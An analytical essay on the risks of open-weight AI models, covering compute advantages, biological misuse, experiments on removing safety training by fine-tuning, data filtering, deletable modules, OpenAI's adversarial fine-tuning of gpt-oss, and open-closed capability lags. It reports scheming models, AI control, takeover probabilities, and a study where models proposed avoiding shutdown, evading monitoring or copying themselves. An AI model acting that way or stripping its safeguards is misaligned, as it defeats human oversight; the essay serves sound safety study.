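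The warning may also be shorter than six months. A commenter on Dickson's first post pointed out that people can add abilities to a model long after its release. Meta published the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone with the necessary hardware could cheaply fine-tune it on a thousand examples to turn it into a reasoning model, which works through many steps before it answers. Nobody could have done this when the model came out. If the leading developers find a dangerous ability through a new training method, people may be able to apply that method to weights they downloaded a year earlier, and stopping further releases would not prevent this.

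### Who has the computing power

Kokotajlo's superintelligent defenders would need hardware as well as a head start. Buck Shlegeris made this part of the argument without assuming an intelligence explosion. In a comment on Dickson's first post, he wrote that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned their models, even if other people run misaligned models without safeguards. He argued that the controlled models can defend against attacks from the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research. By a controlled model, Shlegeris means one whose developer monitors and restricts it in ways that should prevent serious harm even if the model tries to cause it.

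Suppose careful holders have enough hardware to run 990,000 copies of a model and careless holders have enough for 10,000. If both search the same software for flaws, the careful holders have 99 times as many copies searching and should find most of the flaws first. The careless holders may also be a thousand strangers who do not coordinate. But running most of the world's copies does much less to stop one person who needs only a single copy to explain how to make a pathogen.

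Alexander also says he worries less about openness than he did in 2016 because of computing power. OpenAI then planned to publish its work, and he was among the people who objected. They imagined that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could be their own frontier lab. But training the best models takes enormous amounts of hardware, and he now thinks people who download one can use it but not improve on it. He overstates this, since holders can improve a model cheaply, as the Llama 3 example shows. However, the holders in that example used a method that others had already discovered, which is much easier than advancing the frontier.

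In a 2024 online exchange, two safety researchers, apparently Ryan Greenblatt and Nathan Helm-Burger, discussed how far computing power could limit the damage from a powerful open model. Greenblatt accepted that nobody could rule out a small or moderate number of arbitrarily bad actions, whether the person running the model directed them or the model took them on its own. If a few such actions are enough for a catastrophe, he wrote, "we're absolutely in trouble". But he argued that other people's models could not take an unlimited number of bad actions if a few reasonable organisations had most of the world's computing power and kept their own models under control. He thought this limit might prevent the worst cyberattacks, which may depend heavily on scale, and stop rogue people or AI systems from quickly starting their own intelligence explosion.

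Greenblatt then gave two rough probabilities for an outcome in which humans lose control or more than a billion people die:

- About 80%, if a model is openly available, is powerful enough to transform the world, and is scheming, with alignment methods no better than those of early 2024. A scheming model pretends to share people's aims while secretly working against them.
- About 20%, if the model is just as powerful and just as open, but a "magic solution" makes it easy for anyone to avoid a model that is badly misaligned from their own point of view. The solution also has to keep working however capable models become.

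His actual estimate was somewhere between the two, depending on how well the technical problem had been solved and how misaligned models would be by default.

These are one person's guesses, with no calculation behind them. The 20% is more informative for forecasts about many holders. It applies to a world where everyone's AI does what its user wants, so most of the remaining danger must come from what people choose to do with it. A developer could completely solve the problem of controlling its own model and barely reduce that 20%. The 80% is easier to misread because Greenblatt gave no figure for the same scheming model held by a single developer, so nobody can tell how much of the 80% comes from publishing the weights and how much from the model itself.

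Helm-Burger agreed with most of this but thought a catastrophe would require very little hardware. He believed someone with a fine-tuned open model could kill billions of people for less than $100,000, and that they would need only one server with eight graphics processors, or perhaps even eight consumer gaming cards. Greenblatt agreed that monitoring hardware at that scale would probably be too hard. For models of realistic size, he did not think anyone could prevent a competent adversary from doing a little fine-tuning and running the result. He had some hope of preventing this only for models at the top of his range, with about 100 trillion parameters.

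Both therefore accept that an advantage in computing power protects people only from attacks that need a lot of computing power. The advantage also has to last. Another participant in the exchange argued that humans would need vastly more resources than any rogue system, ideally billions of times as many, and that a pause in AI development would never produce such a lead. On this view, careful developers who slow down to make their own systems safer weaken everyone's protection against other people's systems. Dickson raised the same difficulty about the slower ending of *AI 2027*.

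### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

In July 2026, Anthropic and much of the rest of the technology industry publicly disagreed about the balance between offence and defence. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, initially had 25 organisations as signatories, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 235 had signed by early August, including OpenAI, and Microsoft later counted more than 270. Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips for running them.

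The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect, simulate and answer their attacks. It adds that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each is a "single point of failure", while open models, it says, let many people find and fix flaws.

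The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose three teams independently check a program for a flaw, and each has a 1% chance of missing it. The chance that all three miss it is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. More holders make people safer in this case because only one needs to succeed. The earlier calculation gave the opposite result because one failure was enough to cause harm.

Software security is often like the three teams. One person can report a flaw, and the program's maintainers can fix it for every user. In a blog post answering Amodei, the programmer antirez argued that restricting these tools helps attackers, because open-source maintainers outside the AI companies' security programmes find fewer bugs than they otherwise could. But one attacker can also do damage before a fix is released, or afterwards if users are slow to install it.

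The strongest case for the letter's side was the July break-in at Hugging Face, only days earlier, where the safeguards on closed models had hindered the investigation. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to use Chinese models instead, and frustration over this led NVIDIA to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), an open letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that a closed model had caused the attack and an open one had helped to stop it.

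The incident shows that a defender can suffer when the only holder of a model decides who may use it and for what. It is weaker evidence about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The attackers were a closed developer's agents, so the incident didn't show what happens when criminals and defenders both have the best open model. Anthropic and OpenAI could also have solved Hugging Face's problem without publishing any weights, by giving known defenders a version with fewer restrictions.

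Anthropic published Amodei's reply three days after the letter. Unlike his January essay, it discusses models with published weights, which he considers potentially riskier than closed models. But he said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Some officials were reportedly considering a rule against American businesses using Chinese open models. He argued that this would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

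Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example was biology. A capable enough model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defending people would take several years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

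The arguments about head starts and computing power are weakest in biology, which makes it a good test of them. An attacker needs little hardware, and if defenders get six months' warning but need three years to protect people, those people are exposed for two and a half years. Giving thousands of defenders the same model as the attacker does not help much if the slow part is manufacturing vaccines and persuading people to take them.

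The number of deaths this might cause is very uncertain. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, estimated that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. His baseline was a world where only closed models have this ability and strong safeguards protect it. Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about a third of a point, or some allowance for much worse pandemics.

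A commenter on Greenblatt's post compared his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year with history. Adjusted for today's population, epidemics since 1900 have killed an average of about 2.4 million people a year, so another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%. This comparison makes his estimate look less extreme, but doesn't show that the estimate is right.

Alexander is more hopeful about bioterrorism. He notes that most bioterrorists are bad at it, and that the median number of deaths is zero in Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not acting for a state. He also expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He predicts that governments will panic and ban open models while the damage is still small, such as when an anthrax attack kills two people instead of one. He thinks a wave of AI-assisted hacking might alarm them even sooner.

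The median is the wrong figure for this purpose. If 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth starts a pandemic, the median is still zero, and Greenblatt's estimate comes almost entirely from the hundredth. Alexander raises the best objection to the rest of his own argument when he notes that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, that would take three years, and a small attack might well come first. If it doubled every month, governments would have nine months, and no attack might happen in that time. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier.

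A ban could stop the release of stronger models, but it would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Alexander's plan to wait therefore works only if the models available at the time of the first alarming attack would remain too weak to help someone cause a catastrophe, even after years of further fine-tuning.

Two measures could make the biological case less one-sided. Greenblatt thinks better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk as long as AI systems can only help amateurs make known weapons, but not once they can substantially help experts invent new ones. Developers can also leave dangerous virology out of the training data. He guesses this might cut the risk only to a half or a third of its original level, because a determined person could fine-tune the model on the missing data. antirez is more confident in this method. He argues that a model with little training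 in a subject cannot make up for it by reading, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at a time.

Amodei wants to settle the question by requiring tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He says the tests would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an amateur at release, but not what people will add to the weights later or how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers would respond, and the balance between offence and defence depends on both. Alexander also noticed that Amodei had praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and he thought Amodei had left readers to draw the obvious conclusion.

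### The danger of too few holders

The calculations so far assume that a sole holder wants to prevent harm. But a company or government with the only copy of a very powerful model could also use it to seize power. A forecaster who asked only whether the developer could control its model would count this as a success, because every control would work and the model would do exactly what its holder asked.

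*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the arrival of very capable AI could go badly, describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties may reduce some risks, but the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread AI more widely and increase transparency. The July letter warns, on commercial grounds, against leaving critical technology to a few providers. Alexander's concern is freedom. He writes that only open weights can make an AI system truly its user's property, and that without them people may enter the future as "corporate serfs" rather than free yeomen. He thinks there are other ways to avoid this, but fewer and harder ones.

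Amodei also fears concentrated power, which is his main reason for caring less about open weights than his critics suppose. In Anthropic's reply, his first concern is still an authoritarian government with better models than America's, and he ranks misuse and alignment problems second. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army and security ministry. Because nobody else would have a copy, judging safety by the number of holders would make this model look the safest.

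Open weights only partly offset the advantage of those with more computing power. A citizen running a six-month-old model on a rented server cannot match a government running millions of copies of a newer one. Limited computing power restricts what terrorists can do with a downloaded model, but it restricts everyone else too. Downloaded models do make people less dependent on a provider that might cut them off, and they let outsiders study how such systems behave.

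In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that openness about safety methods and goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities seemed to him mostly beneficial in the short term, but he warned that it could make the race to develop advanced AI closer around the time the technology arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that took extra time or reduced performance.

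If Bostrom is right, p depends on n. The simple formula assumes that each holder is as careful among a thousand as it would be alone, but developers with rivals close behind have less time for safety. In a passage Dickson quotes, Aschenbrenner similarly says that the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could decide everything. A sole holder with a long lead can stop when something goes wrong without losing that lead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses this option because DeepCent is two months behind.

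Greenblatt thinks that publishing the weights of models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm, despite the resulting 100,000 deaths a year. He holds this view even though he worries most about AI takeover, to which he gives a probability of roughly 30%. Researchers outside the companies could study and alter the models freely, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do, which might also make it harder for someone to use AI in a coup. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, so he does not campaign for such releases. He thinks much of the benefit would disappear if the companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

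He thinks publication will probably become harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.5, or can copy themselves and adapt without human help. He guesses that large companies and governments will mostly not want to publish such models, so he sees little need to campaign against publication now. That guess has to hold for every developer that reaches this level, because one release would give everyone a copy.

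## Experiments on whether built-in limits survive changes by other people

A developer that publishes a model gives up the six levers it would have over a hosted one, but it still decides what to train into the weights. If limits trained into the weights lasted, they would apply to every holder, and the number of holders would matter much less. Researchers test whether such limits last by acting as a hostile holder. They further train a model that has a built-in limit and measure how much of the limit is left.

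These experiments measure the size of an attack in examples, tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word) or steps. A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

### How thin safety training is

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups found that brief fine-tuning could undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that attackers had consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Some of the experiments used developers' own fine-tuning services, so keeping the weights secret did not fully protect against this. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that people could also undo the safeguards unintentionally, by fine-tuning on harmless data.

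Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden abilities back. If they are right, safety training teaches a model to withhold answers it still has.

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning techniques. That figure comes from research on unlearning and does not cover every kind of safeguard. They also reported that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often undo attempts to delete a concept, such as violence, from its internal representations. They called the technical protections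 for open-weight models "immature".

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make these limits harder to remove. Several of their methods simulate an attacker during training. The attacker tampers with the model, and training then adjusts it so that the same tampering has less effect.

Papers that propose such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Each step uses many examples, so 300 steps at 16 examples a step would be 4,800 examples. That is comparable to the lower claims, but the claims of tens of thousands did not hold up.

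Each method prepares a model for a narrow range of attacks, while anyone with a copy can choose any attack and work on it in private for months. Models that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency, which makes them worse products. Tamper resistance also has to hold against the best attacker rather than the typical one, because others can copy a single success. Thousands of text models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation.

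Another approach is to publish a model with encrypted weights and compute on them without decrypting them, so that people can run the model but cannot read or alter it. Casper and colleagues report that current systems can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Large open-weight models have thousands of times as many.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

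The most durable protection so far comes from leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using all the data for some and first removing documents related to biological threats for others.

The researchers' filter flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. A small classifier could then be used to choose which flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the main phase of training, the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

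The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on this test, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that never shows the model the options side by side.

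One experiment compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful topic comes up. In earlier tests, circuit breaking had been the most tamper-resistant method of its kind.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Put 16 solved examples in the prompt | Better than no defence | Better than filtering |
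| Optimise the wording of the prompt automatically | Better than circuit breaking, on average | Weaker |
| Interfere with the model's internal activity | Weak on multiple-choice questions, strong on the version without options | Stronger on multiple-choice questions, in one variant |
| Fine-tune on Wikipedia text | No effect on the limit | Failed rapidly |
| Fine-tune on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text | Substantial resistance over 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
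| Supply a passage containing the answer | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tune, then supply the passage | Failed | Failed |

Models with both defences withstood more of the individual attacks, but no model withstood the last one.

This resistance to fine-tuning is a large improvement over resistance that lasts only several hundred steps, but it is less impressive when measured in money. The biggest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour for each processor. A hobbyist could afford that, and the researchers did not test what a group with a million dollars could do. An attacker also needs suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues used a research collection that people must register to download, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

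In the open-book experiment, the filtered models did well when they had the right passage, which bears on antirez's argument that a model with little training in a subject cannot make up for it by reading. But this was an easy test of reading, because the researchers had designed all 1,000 questions so that a non-expert could answer them from a single abstract. Planning laboratory work from many papers would be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the passage can read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues are less comfortable with this. They note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field and that the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

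The experiment used small models that had not been trained as chatbots or agents, and even the one trained on unfiltered data scored only about 50% on the full public test. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless material. Nobody knows how much more thoroughly a developer would have to filter the data to prevent that.

Filtering training data seems to work for a whole field of science, but Casper and colleagues found that it did not produce durable limits on simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, or on some narrow scientific topics. Hacking is a hard case because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and a model that cannot write good code is hard to sell.

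O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats. This often raised the models' scores on the test, perhaps because the false documents still made them more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic explains that to offer virology help to a vetted biosecurity laboratory but not to the public, a developer has to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

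Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from a single training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, two are at Anthropic, and one is independent. Amodei had this research in mind when he wrote, in Anthropic's July reply on open weights, that there may be promising ways to make open-weight models safer.

The method adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the shared part of the network learns only some of the time. When it trains on ordinary text, the shared part always learns. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the virology module. The developer can switch the module off for most customers, or delete it before publishing the weights.

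The researchers express the result as a compute ratio. They take the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text on a subject, and ask how early in training an ordinary model had reached the same loss:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match the modified model's loss ÷ training it needs to reach its own final loss

A score of 1 means the modified model is as good as the ordinary one on that subject. A score of 0.6 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training. Deleting the module would ideally bring the score to zero, but general language skill helps a model predict text on any subject. In a trial on children's stories, a model scored 0.61 on one of the removed topics. A model that had never seen stories on that topic scored 0.65, so deleting the module worked about as well as filtering those stories out of the training data.

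In a more realistic trial, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A model with 800 million parameters again roughly matched filtering, and it did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Its score on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). A filter lets unlabelled documents into the shared network, while the modules tend to absorb them. This could matter in practice, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

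To test whether the knowledge was really gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. The modular and filtered models resisted relearning about equally well. A model treated with unlearning recovered most of what it had lost.

O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their attack. Roland and colleagues say their own budget represents a limited adversary, and that a stronger one should expect to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. They tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that removal worked better as models grew, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They did not test the effect of further training to turn the network into an assistant, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. The method is promising, but the results do not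 yet justify relying on it to restrain a determined holder of a frontier model.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that reserves part of the network for a dangerous subject during training and then sets that part to zero. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised parts called experts. According to the paper, dangerous knowledge also stays in its assigned experts during instruction training, so the developer can remove those experts afterwards and publish the rest of the model.

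With either modules or experts, the developer still has the complete model. Deleting a part before publication limits people who download the public version, but not someone who steals the full one.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Most developers of open-weight models test only the version they publish, including its refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

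In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability.

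They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking:

- For biology, the model practised on expert questions and flawed laboratory protocols while searching the web. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.
- For hacking, it practised on 264 competition puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither it nor any other model tested could get through a simulated computer network without hints.

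The altered gpt-oss was compared on biology and hacking with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in its risk framework. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It did not beat o3 on any hacking test.

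OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI released the original model.

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, in August 2025, a capable attacker using the best methods OpenAI knew would probably not have made this model much more dangerous than o3. The study is stronger evidence than a count of refusals. OpenAI was unusually able to play the attacker well, but it also had a stake in the result.

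Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This strengthens their claim that gpt-oss added little to what attackers already had, because it may have added even less than they estimated. But it also means they did not measure how dangerous the whole set of available open models was, and an attacker can choose any of them.

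The comparison with o3 was further limited because OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The altered gpt-oss was therefore below a level that a closed model had reached, or might have reached, before gpt-oss came out. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If five releases in a row each add three points to the best open score, no single increase looks alarming, but the score rises by 15 points.

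Some of the training data had already gone through a filter for dangerous material, and OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The halving made no visible difference, as gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar closed model trained on the full amount. This shows that we can infer little about how much a model knows from its developer's statement that it filtered the data. The result is compatible with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every document they flagged.

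Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking model, such as choosing the best of several possible actions at each step, but none raised its score by more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone attacking a live system, who has to avoid notice, but it would not deter someone searching published software for flaws on their own machines, where no one else is monitoring requests.

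OpenAI's researchers did not try further large-scale training on the documents that had been filtered out, or build elaborate systems in which several models share the work. They also did not test self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's framework, because they judged gpt-oss to be far below the High level and thought a little extra training would not change that. Self-improvement is probably the most relevant of the three dangers to loss of control.

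### Abilities added after release

Months after Llama 3's release, people could turn it into a reasoning model with about a thousand examples, which shows how far a published model can move from the one its developer tested. Casper and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) for the general finding that a little fine-tuning and more reasoning steps can raise a model well above its advertised ability. They call this unused potential a capability overhang and say that researchers understand it poorly in open-weight models.

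A thousand examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics. If the wrapper explanation is right, the model had learned most of the mathematics during its original training, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. Adding reasoning and removing refusals would then be closely related, because in both cases a small amount of further training brings out something the model had already learned. This would also explain why filtering lasts longer than other defences, since a filtered model has learned less that further training could bring out.

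OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss improved the model's hacking only slightly, but this doesn't show that overhangs are small. OpenAI had already given the model extensive reinforcement learning before release, so the attack tested whether more of a known method would help. If Meta had run an equally careful study of Llama 3 in July 2024, using the best public methods of the time, it would have missed the later jump in reasoning, because the cheap method for producing it did not yet exist.

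A test at release therefore gives a minimum for what people will eventually do with the weights. The developer of a hosted model can test again when a new method appears, and restrict or withdraw the model if the result is bad. Once a model is published, the developer can only learn from a second test what people already have. A forecast that treats today's open models as permanently harmless because they passed a test assumes that training methods, search tools and the software around the models will stop improving.

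A developer can reduce the uncertainty by stating what kind of attacker a test represents. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Time is the hardest of these to simulate because, even if OpenAI spent as many millions as an attacker in 2025, it could not use methods that would only be available in 2027. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

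Forecasters could at least estimate the overhang from past cases. They could take open models released one, two and three years ago, apply the best current methods to each, and compare the results with the scores at release. If old models typically gained ten points a year on a test, a new model that scored five points below a danger threshold would reach it in perhaps six months. The average would be a rough guide, since gains might come in jumps, as with reasoning, but using it would be better than assuming no gain.

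### Refusing harm and accepting correction

Almost all of these experiments are about misuse. They test whether a model still refuses a request or still lacks some knowledge after a stranger has altered it. A forecast of loss of control depends instead on whether an altered model will let its new holder correct it and switch it off. The results can differ, because a model that has lost every refusal may still obey its holder perfectly.

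Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes two kinds of steerability by who is steering the model. Authorised steerability is the ability of a model's builders and legitimate users to get the behaviour they want. Unauthorised steerability is attackers' ability to get behaviour the builders have forbidden. People who worry about loss of control want high authorised steerability, while those who worry about misuse want low unauthorised steerability. When a model's weights are published, anyone can use much the same methods for both kinds of steering.

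He tested open-weight Qwen3 models on 76 written scenarios that gave them openings to avoid shutdown, evade monitoring or copy themselves, and added a short instruction to each scenario. With an instruction to put finishing its task first and preserve its ability to act, the 30-billion-parameter assistant version proposed or supported such behaviour in 82% of its answers. The share was 3% when the instruction was to be transparent and accept being overridden. The gap of almost 80 points is too large to put down to noise, although the scenarios were few, another model judged the answers, and what a model writes about a story may differ from what it does with real access to computers.

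The result is mildly reassuring about careful holders, who could get acceptable answers by asking for them. Hoscilowicz suggests that if very capable open-weight models stay this easy to steer, large-scale human misuse may be a bigger danger than AI that nobody can control. But the raw version of the same model, without training as an assistant, still gave bad answers 25% of the time when told to accept being overridden. This may be only because raw models follow all instructions less reliably, or accepting correction may depend on the same small amount of later training that attackers remove so easily.

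Filtering the training data is unlikely to make a model accept being shut down. A developer can leave out virology, but there is no similar set of facts to leave out for this purpose. Someone who holds a copy could also accidentally make the model less willing to be shut down. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A firm that trains a downloaded model on its own records has no particular reason to check whether the model has become harder to correct.

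Hoscilowicz changed only the prompts and left fine-tuning to later work. A fairly simple experiment could test its effect by giving a model the same shutdown scenarios before and after the kinds of fine-tuning that ordinary holders of a copy do, and checking whether the 3% figure changes.

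## Measurements of how soon others get the same capability

Altering a model requires a copy of it, so the risk from altered copies depends on how capable the published models are. In mid-2026, estimates of how far the best published models trailed the best closed ones ranged from six weeks to ten months, with most between four and eight months. A forecaster estimating how long only a few developers will have a new capability has to choose among these figures and judge whether the lag will last.

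### How researchers measure a lag

The usual method is to find how long ago a closed model first scored as well as a new open-weight one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, using an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the first closed model to score as well was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls the time since closed models were at the open model's level the backward-looking gap, and the time open models will need to reach today's best closed model the forward-looking gap. The 3.4 months is a backward-looking gap, so it doesn't measure how long open models will take to reach 60.

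Two models rarely have the same score, so the measured lag depends on which earlier model the analyst chooses as the match. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The lag is therefore about eight months if GPT-5 is the match and about five if Gemini 3 Pro is.

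Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

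The 5% rule can make the lag look shorter when Epoch AI's estimates of two models' scores are less precise, because the weaker model then wins more resamples by luck. This imprecision affects the gap in points less. The gap averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Six or seven months is probably a better estimate of the lag from these data than four.

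Epoch AI had estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025. In a separate Epoch AI analysis that also starts in 2023, Chinese models, both open and closed, trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. American open models such as Meta's Llama probably explain part of the difference, since they shorten the lag of open models but not that of Chinese models.

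### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was level with closed models about two months old, according to DeepSeek's own results. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and chose them before seeing any results. V4 Pro slightly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. But it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, and 46% to 63% on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen.

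CAISI combines such results by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving, V4 Pro would have a chance of about 7%. The formula gives each model a single ability score across all subjects, which describes V4 Pro poorly because it had caught up in mathematics but was far behind on the puzzles.

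Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a similar split. His analysis put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Developers can tune a model to a public test without cheating. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at many AI companies, which buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. Closed developers do it too, so it makes the lag look shorter only if open developers do it more, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible.

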